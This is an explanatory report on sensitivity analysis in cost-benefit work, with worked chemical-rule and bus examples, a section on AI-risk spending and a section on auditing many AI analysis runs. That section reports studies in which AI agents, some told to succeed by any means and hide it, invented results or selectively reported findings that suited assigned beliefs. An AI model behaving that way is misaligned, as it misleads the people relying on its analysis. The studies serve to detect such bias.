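The last step is to specify the values in the request and check that the model uses them. When EconEvals stated an interest rate, the 15 models it tested made choices consistent with that rate 94% to 100% of the time. But those were single choices between two sums, and in a long analysis a model might use the specified values in the main table and return to its defaults in an appendix. The commissioner should therefore check every place where the analysis discounts future amounts or puts a monetary value on deaths.

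## Varying the contested values and showing where the answer changes

If a commissioner asks for a discount rate of 3% and a VSL of $12 million, the analysis will suit people who accept both values. Everyone else will want to know whether their values lead to the same advice. The analyst can tell them by recalculating the result with the other values that people defend, which takes little effort once the analysis is in a spreadsheet or script.

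The city's electric buses start preventing deaths at once, and timing matters more when the benefits come late. Suppose that a government is considering a rule that makes factories replace a chemical that causes cancer many years after exposure. The rule costs $5 billion now and prevents 40 deaths a year in years 11 to 50, or 1,600 in all. (The figures are invented.)

### One rule and nine results

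The net present value depends on the VSL and the discount rate, r:

NPV = 40 × VSL × A(r) − $5 billion

Here A(r) is the sum of 1 / (1 + r)ᵗ over years 11 to 50. It is 22.4 at 2%, 17.2 at 3% and 6.8 at 7%. The results below are in billions of dollars.

| VSL | 2% | 3% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | −0.5 | −1.6 | −3.6 |
| $12 million | +5.8 | +3.3 | −1.7 |
| $20 million | +13.0 | +8.8 | +0.4 |

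The rule passes in five of nine cells, but that count means little because the analyst chose the rows and columns. A row for a VSL of $3 million would add three failures but no information about the chemical. The grid is useful because it shows where net benefits change sign.

Many analysts would start from a central case, here 3% and $12 million, and vary one input at a time instead of calculating the whole grid. That covers only the middle row and the middle column and gives a range of −$1.7 billion to +$8.8 billion. It misses all four corners, so the true range is much wider. The rule also appears to pass at 2% and fail at 7%, but a low VSL reverses the first result and a high VSL reverses the second.

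Smaller changes can combine in the same way. Raising the discount rate from 3% to 4% alone leaves the rule with a net benefit of $1.4 billion, and lowering the VSL from $12 million to $8 million alone leaves a net benefit of $0.5 billion. Making both changes produces a net cost of $0.7 billion, so an analyst who tried each change separately would mistakenly call the result robust.

Varying one input at a time misses a larger share of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) explain this with geometry in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*. If three inputs form the sides of a cube, varying one at a time from the centre stays within the largest sphere that fits inside, which fills about half of the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space. If each of those ten inputs can take three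 values, there are 59,049 combinations, and varying one at a time covers 21 of them.

Varying one value at a time is not enough here, because the effects multiply rather than add. An extra $1 million on the VSL adds $0.9 billion to the net present value at a 2% discount rate, but less than $0.3 billion at 7%. The same is true of the social cost of carbon. According to *Meta-emulation* (2025), one more percentage point of pure time preference (δ) lowers it by $66 per ton of carbon at the median, by $11 at the 5th percentile and by $329 at the 95th. The effect of δ therefore depends on the other assumptions, and an analysis that gives a single figure for it should also report those assumptions.

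### Breakeven values

A grid shows only the values that the analyst thought of. A breakeven value lets readers check their own. Setting the net present value to zero gives

breakeven VSL = $5 billion / (40 × A(r))

The same calculation works for factual inputs. The last column shows how many deaths a year the rule would have to prevent to break even at a VSL of $12 million.

| Discount rate | Breakeven VSL | Breakeven deaths a year |
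|---|---|---|
| 2% | $5.6 million | 19 |
| 3% | $7.3 million | 24 |
| 7% | $18.4 million | 61 |

At a VSL of $12 million, the breakeven discount rate is about 5%. It is 1.6% at $5 million and 7.4% at $20 million.

The central VSLs of the three US agencies run from $10.7 million to $14.2 million. All of them are above the breakeven value at a 3% discount rate and below it at 7%, so whether the rule passes depends on the discount rate and not on which agency's VSL is used. Suppose also that toxicologists think the true number of deaths is between 30 and 50 a year. At a VSL of $12 million, the rule passes throughout that range at 3% and fails throughout it at 7%. A better estimate of the deaths would not change the advice either, so paying for more toxicology to settle the dispute would waste money.

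OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023), the revoked version of the US guidance, called breakeven values "switch points". If a plausible alternative assumption changed the sign of the net benefits, it advised agencies to do further analysis to help determine which assumption was more appropriate. That is good advice for assumptions about the number of deaths, but further analysis cannot settle the discount rate.

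A breakeven calculation also holds every other assumption fixed, including unlisted ones. The grid keeps the VSL constant for fifty years. If it grew by 1.117% a year, as the US health department assumes, the middle cell would rise from +$3.3 billion to +$6.2 billion, a bigger change than lowering the discount rate from 3% to 2% would make. The inputs are also not independent. Someone who expects incomes to grow slowly has a reason to lower both the discount rate and the growth rate of the VSL, and for this rule the two changes partly cancel.

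### When to calculate shares of the variance

Readers can see from the grid what matters when there are two contested inputs, but with twenty they need a summary. The usual choice is variance-based sensitivity analysis (also called Sobol analysis, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol), which divides the variation in the results among the inputs.

The three rows of the nine results average −$1.9 billion, +$2.4 billion and +$7.4 billion. These averages differ only because the VSL does, and their variance is 53% of the variance of all nine results. This share is the VSL's first-order index, and it means that if everyone agreed on a VSL, the variance would fall by 53% on average. The column averages give the discount rate a first-order index of 38%. The remaining 9% is the interaction, which arises because the two inputs multiply each other. Adding it to each input's own share gives the total-order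 index, which is 62% for the VSL and 47% for the discount rate.

A large gap between an input's two indices is a sign that varying that input alone will mislead. *Solving stochastic climate-economy models* (2024) found such gaps for the effects of two climate model inputs, the sensitivity of temperature and the damage from warming, on emissions. It also found that the indices for carbon intensity, the emissions per unit of output, were below 1% throughout, so a modeller could fix carbon intensity at one value with almost no effect on the results.

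The standard method needs roughly N × (k + 2) runs for k inputs, where N is often a thousand or more. With N at a thousand, twenty inputs take about 22,000 runs. A spreadsheet model can do that in seconds, while a large climate model may take weeks. The method is worthwhile when there are too many inputs for a grid, when they probably interact, or when the analyst has to decide which facts to research. Saltelli and colleagues also say that varying all the inputs together usually reveals an error in the model, which is a reason to try it on AI-written code.

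But the variance shares depend on the ranges the analyst chose. Without the 7% column, the discount rate's first-order index falls from 38% to about 6%. The shares also don't show whether the contested values change the decision. If the rule cost $1 billion instead of $5 billion, it would pass in all nine cells and nobody would need to argue about the VSL, but the shares would be the same. An analyst who reports variance shares should therefore report breakeven values too.

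### Why averaging over values hides a disagreement

The variance calculation above weighted the nine cells equally, as if the discount rate and the VSL had been chosen at random. Many analyses go further and report the average result. At a VSL of $12 million, equal weights on the three discount rates give an average of +$2.4 billion. A reader who sees only that figure would conclude that the rule is worth adopting and couldn't tell that it fails the cost-benefit test at one of the three rates.

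Averaging makes sense for the number of deaths. If 20 and 60 a year are equally likely, the government can plan for 40, because its errors will tend to cancel out over many such rules. Disagreements about values don't cancel out in this way. People who favour 7% because public money should earn as much as private investment think the rule is a bad use of $5 billion, and they don't see their view as having a one-in-three chance of being right.

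The average also depends on which positions the analyst lists. Adding a 5% rate to the other three lowers it from $2.4 billion to $1.8 billion, even though no one's view of the right rate has changed. An AI system that receives a list of published rates and a request to "include uncertainty" may well run a simulation that draws from the list with equal weights, and those weights will appear only in the code.

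DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, make the same distinction in the Ramsey rule, between the growth forecast and the two normative parameters. A planner can also be unsure about the normative parameters, but only about which values to adopt or whose values to represent. An analyst can apply this distinction by averaging over growth forecasts, which is one source of declining discount rates, and keeping the results for each ethical position separate.

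The distinction can change results a lot. Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, reanalysed a survey in which Weitzman had asked economists for their discount rates. If the economists were all forecasting the same unknown rate, each extra answer narrows the range. If they disagreed about ethics, extra answers don't narrow it, and the low rates come to dominate the distant future. Treating the answers as ethical disagreement triples the social cost of carbon. The survey data are the same in both cases, so an analyst who averages them has to say whether the answers are forecasts or ethical judgments.

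Some people defend averaging specifically for ethical disagreement. *Harnessing uncertainty*, a Shaping Tomorrow's World blog post on climate economics, argues that combining rates into one is most justified when they come from irreducible differences of opinion. The best argument for this is practical, since a government has to adopt the rule or not, and either choice will go against somebody's values. That is true, but it makes the weights in the average a political choice, which the analysis should defend openly.

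### Alternatives to a single average

The simplest alternative is to report a separate result for each ethical position, with the reasons next to the numbers. Each position should be a set of values that one person could consistently hold. Three positions for the chemical rule might look like this.

| Position | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public money should earn as much as private investment | 7%, VSL of $12 million | −$1.7 billion |
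| Later wellbeing counts the same, but a dollar does less for richer people | δ = 0, η = 1.25 and growth of 1.5%, so 1.9%; VSL of $12 million | +$6.1 billion |
| Every year of life counts equally, whoever lives it | 3%, $611,000 per year of life, ten years lost per death | −$1.4 billion |

This table shows a minister what adopting the rule would commit the government to. But *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty* notes that people who hold other ethical frameworks may not find such rankings compelling. Someone who thinks that factories have no right to expose people to the chemical, for example, will reject all three rows.

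The analyst can also look for an option that does well under every position. Suppose a narrower rule covers only the worst factories, costs $0.5 billion and prevents 20 deaths a year. Its results are below, again in billions of dollars.

| VSL | 2% | 3% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | +1.7 | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| $12 million | +4.9 | +3.6 | +1.1 |
| $20 million | +8.5 | +6.4 | +2.2 |

The narrow rule beats doing nothing in all nine cells, so people who disagree about the values can still agree to adopt at least that rule. Whether to go further depends on the values. The narrow rule beats the full rule in six cells, but the full rule is better with a VSL of $12 million and a discount rate of 2%, or a VSL of $20 million and a rate of 2% or 3%.

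An analyst can choose between the two rules without assigning weights by using minimax regret, which means picking the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret under a given position is how much worse it is than the best option by that position's standard. The full rule's largest regret is $3.8 billion, at 7% and $5 million, and the narrow rule's is $4.5 billion, at 2% and $20 million. The analyst would therefore pick the full rule, even though the narrow rule does better in most cells and has the higher average (+$3.3 billion against +$2.6 billion). Without the $20 million row, the narrow rule's largest regret falls to $0.9 billion, and the analyst would pick it instead.

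DeCanio and colleagues applied minimax regret to climate policy. They combined six climate models with seven discount rates from 1% to 7%, then compared the best policy for each of the 42 pairs and a policy of doing nothing. They repeated this for nine combinations of abatement cost and climate damage. The chosen policy was always designed for a 2% discount rate, and in seven of the nine combinations it kept peak warming below 2°C.

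They see the method as a way to build consensus, since it has the appealing property of limiting how badly a policy can turn out by anyone's standard. But it is less neutral than it looks, because it favours whoever has most at stake in dollars. In one of their examples, at a rate of 1%, doing nothing costs 42% of the present value of all future GDP and the best policy costs 3.5%. At 5%, doing nothing costs 0.79% and the best policy 0.51%. The regret from doing nothing is therefore 38.5 percentage points at the low rate and about 0.3 at the high one, which gives people who favour low rates nearly all the influence. The lowest rate in the range also matters, and they chose it partly because their model has no solution at a rate of zero.

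The remaining alternative is to put explicit weights on the moral views. This gives a single figure, as averaging does, but readers can see the weights and replace them. Analysts can also calculate the breakeven weight, at which the answer changes. At a VSL of $12 million, the full rule passes unless the 7% position gets more than about 72% of the weight, with the rest split equally between 2% and 3%. Many people who dislike weighting moral views could still say whether the 7% position deserves more than that.

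In *Non-paternalistic social discounting*, Millner tries to remove the disagreement instead. Millner shows that experts with different views must agree on the parameters of the long-run discount rate if they all want to avoid imposing their opinions on others. But an expert can reject that condition. Someone who thinks people in 2150 should count equally, whatever anybody today prefers, may regard equal weight as a matter of justice rather than paternalism.

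### Whether wide ranges let officials pick the answer

A range from −$3.6 billion to +$13.0 billion seems to permit any decision, because officials who support or oppose the rule can cite whichever corner of the grid favors their position. This is a serious objection and one reason governments prescribe a single value.

A single figure only moves the discretion to whoever chose the figure, and makes it harder for outsiders to see. If the grid is published, an official who rejects the rule has to defend a discount rate above about 5% or a low VSL, and critics can check whether the same official used those values for the last rule.

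Analysts can also manipulate ranges, narrowing them to make a favoured result look firm or widening them to make an unwelcome one look inconclusive. Saltelli and colleagues cite the economist Edward Leamer's suspicion that analysts "massage" the uncertainty in their inputs until they get the results they want. Saltelli and colleagues recommend sensitivity auditing, in which the analyst looks for inputs whose uncertainty somebody has exaggerated or played down.

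The commissioner can fix the ranges before anyone has seen a result, and require a reason for each end. In the grid, $20 million is near the top of the US health department's range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million, but $5 million is below that range, so whoever included that row should explain why. The report can lead with the result at official values, so that projects remain comparable, and put the grid straight after it. The decision-maker can then state in writing which values the decision relies on. An official could still choose values to fit a conclusion, but doing so repeatedly would leave a record of inconsistent choices.

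### Spending on catastrophic AI risk

The same methods apply to policy on AI itself. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, calculates what share of GDP the United States should spend on reducing the chance that AI kills everyone. In the main case, that chance is 1%, and the catastrophe happens either after ten years or never. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The VSL is $10 million, the discount rate is about 1% a year, and people not yet born are given no weight.

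The best share of GDP to spend, s, balances the consumption that people give up against the lives they can expect to save. With these assumptions, it solves

e^(6.93s) = k × (1 − s)²

where k is 4.23 and rises in proportion to the risk, the VSL and the discount factor for the ten-year wait. The answer is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. If k is below 1, the best amount to spend is zero.

Whether the risk is 1% is a question of fact, although a very hard one, so holding the risk at 1% isolates the contested values. Jones gives the results in the 1% column, and the other results follow from the same equation.

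| VSL | 1% discount rate | 3% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 8.3% | 6.2% | 1.9% |
| $10 million | 15.8% | 13.7% | 9.6% |
| $15 million | 20.2% | 18.1% | 14.0% |

Every cell is above 1% of GDP, which Gilson (2026) puts at more than $310 billion a year. If the risk is 1% and money reduces it as effectively as Jones assumes, people with quite different values should agree on spending a great deal, though not on how much. The discount rate matters less here than it did for the chemical rule because the wait is only ten years.

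Changing the factual assumptions can reverse the advice. The breakeven risk, below which no spending is worthwhile, is 0.24% in the main case and ranges from 0.16% to 0.84% across the grid. Halving the risk to 0.5% lowers the best share from 15.8% to 8.3%. Using the lowest VSL with the highest discount rate instead lowers it to 1.9%, and making both changes lowers it to zero.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the length of the wait and the VSL, which ranged from $5 million to $15 million. The average share was 8.1%, and a third of the runs gave zero, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Jones has factual reasons for the VSL range, such as possible errors in existing estimates, but a VSL is partly a value judgement, so the 8.1% combines uncertainty about facts with disagreement about values.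 The grid and the breakeven risk keep facts and values separate. A VSL is also only suitable for risks up to about 1%, even for one person.

In its comments on the 2023 draft of the US guidance, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) suggested a discount rate of zero for irreversible effects in a narrow set of cases, or at least lower rates for longer-lasting effects. It reasoned that discounting assumes a resource is worth more now because people can invest it and have more later. Nobody can invest a resource that a policy has destroyed, so on this view its value stays the same over time.

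The argument counters only one of the reasons for discounting. Future people may still be richer, which the Ramsey rule counts separately. Although nobody can invest an extinct species, a government could have invested the money it spent on saving a species. The argument does support letting the value of an irreplaceable thing rise as it becomes scarcer. If that value grows by 2% a year and the discount rate is 3%, the two nearly cancel, and the analysis needs no special rate.

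A zero rate would also be hard to confine, because death is irreversible and a literal reading would therefore cover almost every safety rule. The chemical rule would then pass at any VSL above $3.1 million. If the analyst still discounted the costs at 3%, delaying the whole rule by a year would save $146 million in present value and still prevent 1,600 deaths, but a year later. Delay would therefore appear better than acting every year. This problem does not arise for a one-time loss such as extinction, because waiting may mean losing the chance to prevent it.

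In its final 2023 text, OMB kept the principle that analysts should discount all future effects, and it suggested real-options analysis, which puts a value on waiting for information, for irreversible harm. Suppose that releasing an AI system brings $5 billion in benefits but has a 10% chance of causing $40 billion of permanent damage. Releasing it now is worth $1 billion on average. If a year of testing costs $0.5 billion and would reveal whether the system is dangerous, testing first is worth $4 billion on average, because the developer can cancel the release if it is. Waiting is better here because the damage can't be undone, and the analyst can show this without changing the discount rate.

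In Jones's calculation, a zero discount rate raises the best share of GDP to spend on AI risk only from 15.8% to 16.9%. Counting one future generation, as large as the present population and with lives worth twice as much, raises it to 29.5%. People who want more spending on AI risk for the sake of future generations would do better to argue for counting them than for a lower discount rate.

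## Using many AI runs to uncover hidden choices

A grid varies only the choices that somebody has listed. If nobody notices that the bus analysis ignores deaths in the next town, no row of the grid will include them. One way to find such choices is to have many analysts do the same work separately and see where their analyses differ. This takes months with people, but AI agents can do it in a day or two.

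Researchers already had two methods for studying how much a result depends on the analyst. In a multiverse analysis, one team lists the defensible options at each step, such as which outliers to drop, then runs every combination and reports how the conclusion varies. In a many-analyst study, independent teams get the same data and question, and each chooses its own analysis. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a well-known case in which 29 teams tested whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin, and 20 found significant evidence of bias. Few many-analyst studies exist because they are slow and expensive to organise.

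An AI agent can read the data, write the code and draft the report by itself. In the experiments reported in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), one analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. At that price, an analyst can run a hundred analyses for about $168 to see how much the answer depends on the choices made in each, though someone who wants a particular answer can also run them and publish only the one they like.

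### Steering agents towards a conclusion

Bertran and colleagues gave agents the soccer data, data from an experiment on whether AI tools slow programmers down, and US survey data on television news and political views. They combined four models with five personas, which are instructions that tell an agent what attitude to take. One told the agent to doubt the hypothesis, one to be neutral and one to believe it. The other two told the agent to search for supporting evidence, and the more extreme one also told it to succeed by any means and not to mention this in the report.

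An AI auditor read the full log of each run and rejected runs with serious flaws, such as invented results. It passed 3,303 of 4,946 runs. Agents with the most extreme persona supported the hypothesis more often than the doubters did, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the data set. The auditor rejected 57% of the most extreme persona's runs and 21% of the doubters' runs, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

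In that study, simply believing or doubting the hypothesis made only a modest difference, but Miao and colleagues found that belief alone can be enough to sway an analysis. For each of four disputed questions, including whether immigration affects support for the welfare state and whether coffee is good for health, they gave one belief to 20 agents and an opposing belief to another 20. They told all the agents to analyse the data rigorously and asked none for a particular result. Each agent tried 100 specifications (complete sets of analytical choices) in ten rounds of ten, then picked one to report.

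AI agents with pro-immigration views tended to report that immigration raises support for welfare, while those with anti-immigration views tended to report that it lowers support. The gap was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with such views who had analysed the same data. A smaller gap remained after the immigration figures were shuffled, which removed any real link to welfare attitudes.

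The logs show that agents with opposing beliefs had nearly identical results after one round and diverged later. One anti-immigration agent took a negative estimate as evidence for its view, while a pro-immigration agent blamed a very similar estimate on differences between countries and tried another model. At the end, agents also tended to pick results that suited their beliefs. This may explain why beliefs had less effect on the results of Bertran and colleagues' agents, which did not have to try 100 specifications and so had fewer chances to drift.

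Reviewers who saw only a summary of the final analysis usually found nothing wrong. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the 160 reports, and a three-person expert panel checked 40 of them and passed 31 by majority. A reviewer of a cost-benefit analysis would probably also miss that its author had discarded 19 other drafts.

Miao and colleagues propose comparing a reported result with the results of many other analyses of the same data. If the reported result is t, its m-value is

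m = 2 × min(share of analyses with a result ≤ t, share of analyses with a result ≥ t)

An m-value below 0.05 puts a result among the most extreme 5%. The agents' logs contained 4,392 acceptable specifications for the immigration question, and 13.5% of the human researchers' results were in the most extreme 5% of that set. Miao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of selective reporting. It could also mean that the agents tried a narrower range of methods than the human researchers did, since about a fifth of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that no agent had used.

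### Fixing the options before seeing results

An analyst who lists the options after seeing the results can leave out the inconvenient ones. Gao and Xiao (2026) designed the study in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* to prevent this. They examined 324 papers that use 13 natural experiments, which are events, such as a new state law, that affect some firms and not others. For each paper, one agent listed the analytical choices and the options for each. A second agent rated every option as valid, questionable or invalid under written rules and dropped the invalid ones. It combined the remaining options for the four to eight choices that seemed to matter most, and it also set the statistical test. Another agent estimated the alternative analyses only after these steps were complete, and no agent checked its own work.

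The grids contained 62,409 specifications. On average, 68% of a paper's specifications gave an effect in the published direction, but only 25% were also statistically significant at the 10% level. In 16% of the papers that claimed an effect in a particular direction, a single choice decided the result. One paper's claim held in every specification that used one estimation method, but in only 2% of those that used another. The papers did not discuss 42% of the choices that most threatened their claims.

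A true effect can lose significance in a specification that adds noise, so these figures do not show that three quarters of finance research is wrong. Gao and Xiao reproduced only 42% of the main estimates, usually from data they had rebuilt themselves. When they found the original data or code, they reproduced 83%, so some of the apparent fragility may come from the rebuilt data.

### Choices missing from every list

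A list fixed in advance can still omit choices that nobody thought of. When Bertran and colleagues used a fixed checklist to sort some of their soccer agents' decisions, a third of the decisions did not fit. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) built a list from the analyses themselves, using 204 of those AI runs and 19 by human teams. It uses language models to divide each script into decisions, merge decisions that do the same thing and group those that remain into sets of alternatives. Two options count as alternatives if a competent analyst could not do both in the same script.

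The system found 317 choices, with 777 options in total. Seventeen of the choices were both common and contested. Of the most common decision points, 60% had no counterpart in the earlier checklist. The written reports alone revealed only about 64% of the decisions in AI runs and 53% in human ones, so someone looking for a hidden discount rate should also read the code or the spreadsheet.

The list is approximate. When Balaji and colleagues repeated the grouping step on identical input, the number of choices ranged from about 281 to 317, although the common ones were stable.

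Comparing runs cannot reveal a choice that every run makes in the same way. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 agents test six hypotheses about trading in a large stock fund. All 150 fitted a linear trend, whereas 58% of human teams in an earlier study of similar questions calculated relative changes. The wording of the instructions may have encouraged the agents to fit trends. Some choices also depended on the model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running on Claude Sonnet used one kind of statistic and every agent running on Claude Opus used another, so a researcher who had used only Opus would have seen no disagreement about the measure.

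Letting the agents see each other's work did not produce useful agreement. Written reviews by other agents left the spread of results almost unchanged. Showing agents the five top-rated reports greatly reduced the spread among those using similar measures, but mostly because the agents copied those reports. When measuring trading volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to counting shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars.

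In the same paper, Gao and Xiao tested ten published studies with a grid fixed in advance, at a median cost of $56 per study, and then repeated the work with another company's model. The two models reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten. For one of the other four, the second model never proposed controlling for a trend that existed before the policy began, and 46% of its specifications supported the published claim, compared with 10% of the first model's. They therefore recommend combining lists of options from several models.

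### Questions of framing and value

*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to questions that data can't answer, such as whether we should fear death. Its system turns a question into a tree of decisions. The first decision might be whether to ask what death takes from us or what it is like to face it. Each option leads to further decisions and eventually to an answer, and users can go back, choose differently and see what answer they reach.

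One agent writes the tree, a second checks it and a third repairs the faults. Two of the six checks would be especially useful in policy analysis. In the completeness check, the second agent tries to think of a plausible option that is missing. In the faithfulness check, it tests whether choosing an option commits the user to anything that the option does not mention. A tree that offered "use the official discount rate" would fail this check if that option also removed all effects after 2055.

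Fifteen students tried the system, five each in philosophy, poetry and AI alignment annotation (deciding how an AI assistant should answer a contentious request). Each philosophy student wrote a short essay after talking to ChatGPT, then explored the tree and revised the essay. One reversed their answer, two changed a definition or a conclusion, one restructured the essay and one added open questions. In the alignment group, two of the five changed their view of the ideal answer. Participants said they could see the assumptions behind an answer more easily than with ChatGPT, but one found the tree "overwhelming" and another worried about "losing the plot".

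The study is too small to show how often people would change their minds. Everyone used the tree last, so some revisions may have come from more time to think. The same model also wrote, checked and repaired the trees, and the researchers had tuned the system with one expert in each field.

For the city's buses, the first decision in a tree might be whether the council wants to compare costs with benefits or guarantee every resident a minimum standard of air quality. A grid of discount rates would not include that choice. The philosophy trees had 60 decisions on average, so a council would need a much shorter one.

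### What carries over to cost-benefit analysis

None of these experiments had agents write a cost-benefit analysis, and apart from the conceptual trees they mostly concern empirical choices. The method should still help to find value judgements that nobody stated. Suppose that a batch of runs on the buses turns up two choices that the city had not listed. (The choices are invented, and the results use a discount rate of 2.4% and a VSL of $10 million.)

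| Choice found in some runs | Kind | Net present value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | | +$3.7 million |
| Cleaner air prevents deaths only after five years | Fact | +$1.6 million |
| Only city residents count, and a third of the prevented deaths are in the next town | Value judgement | −$2.6 million |

The second choice reverses the advice. The city can now decide openly whether to count effects on its neighbours. Repeating the analysis with more discount rates would not have revealed this choice.

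The number of runs that left the neighbours out is not evidence about whether the city should leave them out. Similarly, the share of runs that favour a policy means as little as the share of cells that favour it in a grid, because it depends on how many times the analyst runs each model. Suppose all the runs use a VSL of $14.2 million, and at that value electric buses win with a discount rate of 3% and lose with 7%. Model A uses 3% in 18 of its 20 runs and 7% in the rest, while model B uses 3% in only five of its 20. Electric then wins in 23 of 40 runs, or 58%. If the analyst runs model A 60 times instead of 20 and it behaves the same way, electric wins in 74% of runs.

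Personas make the share of runs that choose an option even less informative. An agent told that public money should earn as much as private investment will probably use a discount rate of about 7%, so the number of runs at 7% mostly reflects how many agents were told this. Personas are useful for finding options that a neutral agent would not try, but the number of persona runs that choose an option should not be treated as support for it.

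An extreme m-value is also weaker evidence against an analysis when the dispute is about values. Stern's δ of 0.1% was well below what was conventional at the time, so runs based on the 2006 literature would probably have put the Stern Review far out in the tail. That would have been a good reason to ask where the 0.1% came from, but it would not have refuted Stern's argument for it.

Auditing AI runs is only partly suited to cost-benefit analysis. An auditor can reject a run for mistakenly applying a discount rate that includes inflation to amounts that exclude it. But if the auditor also rejects a pure rate of time preference (δ) of zero as non-standard, it removes an ethical position from the results before anyone has seen it. Gao and Xiao compared three models as judges of statistical methods and found that they agreed where textbooks have a settled answer and disagreed where several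 methods are defensible. AI auditors would probably disagree about contested values too, so a person should decide which values to allow and publish the reasons.

### How to run the exercise

Looking for unlisted choices takes a few more steps than the earlier test of a model's defaults.

1. Hold a trial round. Ask agents running on several models to plan the analysis and list every choice it involves, without calculating a result. Add choices from other countries' guidance and from people whom the policy would affect.
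2. Fix the list of choices and options before anyone sees a net present value. Fix the models, personas, number of runs and grounds for rejecting a run at the same time, and publish the plan with its date.
3. Run each agent in isolation. In trial runs for the stock fund study, agents that could reach each other's files copied from them. Include a neutral persona and some with opposing interests, such as a taxpayers' group and a resident of the next town.
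4. Extract every value from the code and the spreadsheets as well as the text, along with every effect that a run left out. Mark each one as a fact, a forecast or a value judgement.
5. Add any new value judgements to the grid, with their breakeven values, and label them as late additions.
6. Publish all the runs, including the rejected ones and the reasons for rejecting them, together with the prompts.

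Finding the hidden choices may cost more than running the analyses. Three models, five personas and 20 runs of each combination make 300 runs, which would cost about $500 at $1.68 each. The ForkSCOPE study spent $804 on sorting 223 analyses, and at that rate sorting 300 would cost about $1,100.

An agency could still run a private batch first and then write a plan that leads to the result it wants. Critics can look for this by doing their own runs with other models and a longer list of options, which a local newspaper could afford at these prices.

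## What an AI-generated analysis should disclose, and how to review it

A newspaper that repeats the city's bus analysis with other models may well get a different answer. Its reporters can explain the difference only if the city has published the values it used. They also need to know who chose those values, which is often unclear with an AI draft, even to the official who commissioned it.

### A table of value assumptions

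The easiest way to publish this is in a table near the front of the analysis, with a row for each normative parameter. Two such rows for the buses are shown below as columns to fit the page. The finance director and the dates are invented. The main result is a net present value of +$3.7 million, and each column holds the other column's value fixed.

| | Discount rate | Value of a statistical life |
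|---|---|---|
| Value | 2.4% a year after inflation, with no addition for risk | $10 million, constant for fifteen years |
| Who chose it | The city's finance director, on 3 March, before the first run | The model, because the request did not specify a VSL |
| Reason | Wellbeing counts for 0.5% less with each year of delay, incomes will grow by 1.5% a year, and η is 1.25 | None in the draft. The finance director later accepted the figure as close to the EPA's $10.7 million |
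| Main alternatives and their defenders | 1.9%: people who think later wellbeing should count equally. 3%: US guidance, for costs that fall on household spending. 7%: people who think public money should earn as much as private investment | $6.8 million: the OECD, for a US household with the median income. $8.5 million: the OECD's US average. $14.2 million: the US Transportation Department |
| Breakeven value | 3.6% | $8.0 million |
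| Effect on the result | +$5.3 million at 1.9%, +$1.8 million at 3%, −$8.1 million at 7% | −$2.3 million at $6.8 million, +$0.8 million at $8.5 million, +$11.5 million at $14.2 million |

A consultant's analysis can often omit the second line, because a reader can ask the consultant where a figure came from. In an AI draft, the 2.4% might come from the request, from standing instructions added by the software's vendor, from a document the model found, or from the model's default. The commissioner has to read the prompts and the code to find out which.

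This line is harder to fill in when a value comes from official guidance. If nobody mentioned a rate and the model used 7% because it found Circular A-4, the rate is official, but the model chose to use that guidance. The circular applies to federal agencies, and a city need not follow it. The entry should therefore read "the model, following Circular A-4". The label "official guideline" should cover only guidance that the commissioner has to follow or has told the model to follow.

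The reason should be one that a named person is willing to defend. A model will explain its $10 million if asked afterwards, but the explanation may have little to do with how it arrived at the figure. The table shows that the draft gave no reason. That is a weakness because the breakeven value is $8.0 million, so the advice depends on a number that nobody at the city had thought about before the draft arrived.

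The breakeven values depend on each other. The breakeven VSL rises from $8.0 million to $9.0 million at a discount rate of 3%, and to $15.9 million at 7%. A grid of results therefore still belongs next to the table.

Some rows will have no number. Whether to count deaths in the next town is a value judgement that can reverse the advice on the buses, so it needs a row near the top. Every effect the analysis describes only in words also needs a row, which should give its implicit value as zero. The row for the quieter streets can go in an appendix, because that effect doesn't change the advice at 2.4%.

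The table also needs a short statement about how the city used AI. A label such as "AI-assisted" would not help much. A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, points out that agencies can use language models at every stage of making a policy, in too many ways to categorise. A useful statement is more specific:

> Model A drafted this analysis on 5 March. We specified the discount rate but not the VSL. We ran the same request 20 times and picked one draft at random. The model used a VSL of $10 million in 14 drafts, a higher value in three, and $7.4 million in the other three, which recommended diesel. The annex contains all 20 drafts, the prompts and the vendor's standing instructions.

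This shows readers that the recommendation was partly luck. The city could fix that by choosing a VSL itself and rerunning the analysis.

### Who should choose the values

Official defaults make results comparable and stop analysts from picking whichever figure suits them, but they are less tailored to each case. A national VSL may not suit a poor city that has to pay for its own buses, and a new government can change the default for unrelated reasons. Official defaults also don't always settle the decision, since the two US discount rates lead to opposite recommendations on the buses.

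Elected decision-makers have a good claim to choose these values, because they answer to voters for the budget and choosing a VSL is partly a decision about how to spend it. But a council that has already promised electric buses has a reason to choose a low discount rate. The council would do better to choose its values at the start of its term and apply them to every project. Few councillors will have a view on η, but they can say how much of a dollar could be lost in moving from a richer person to a poorer one before the transfer stops being worthwhile.

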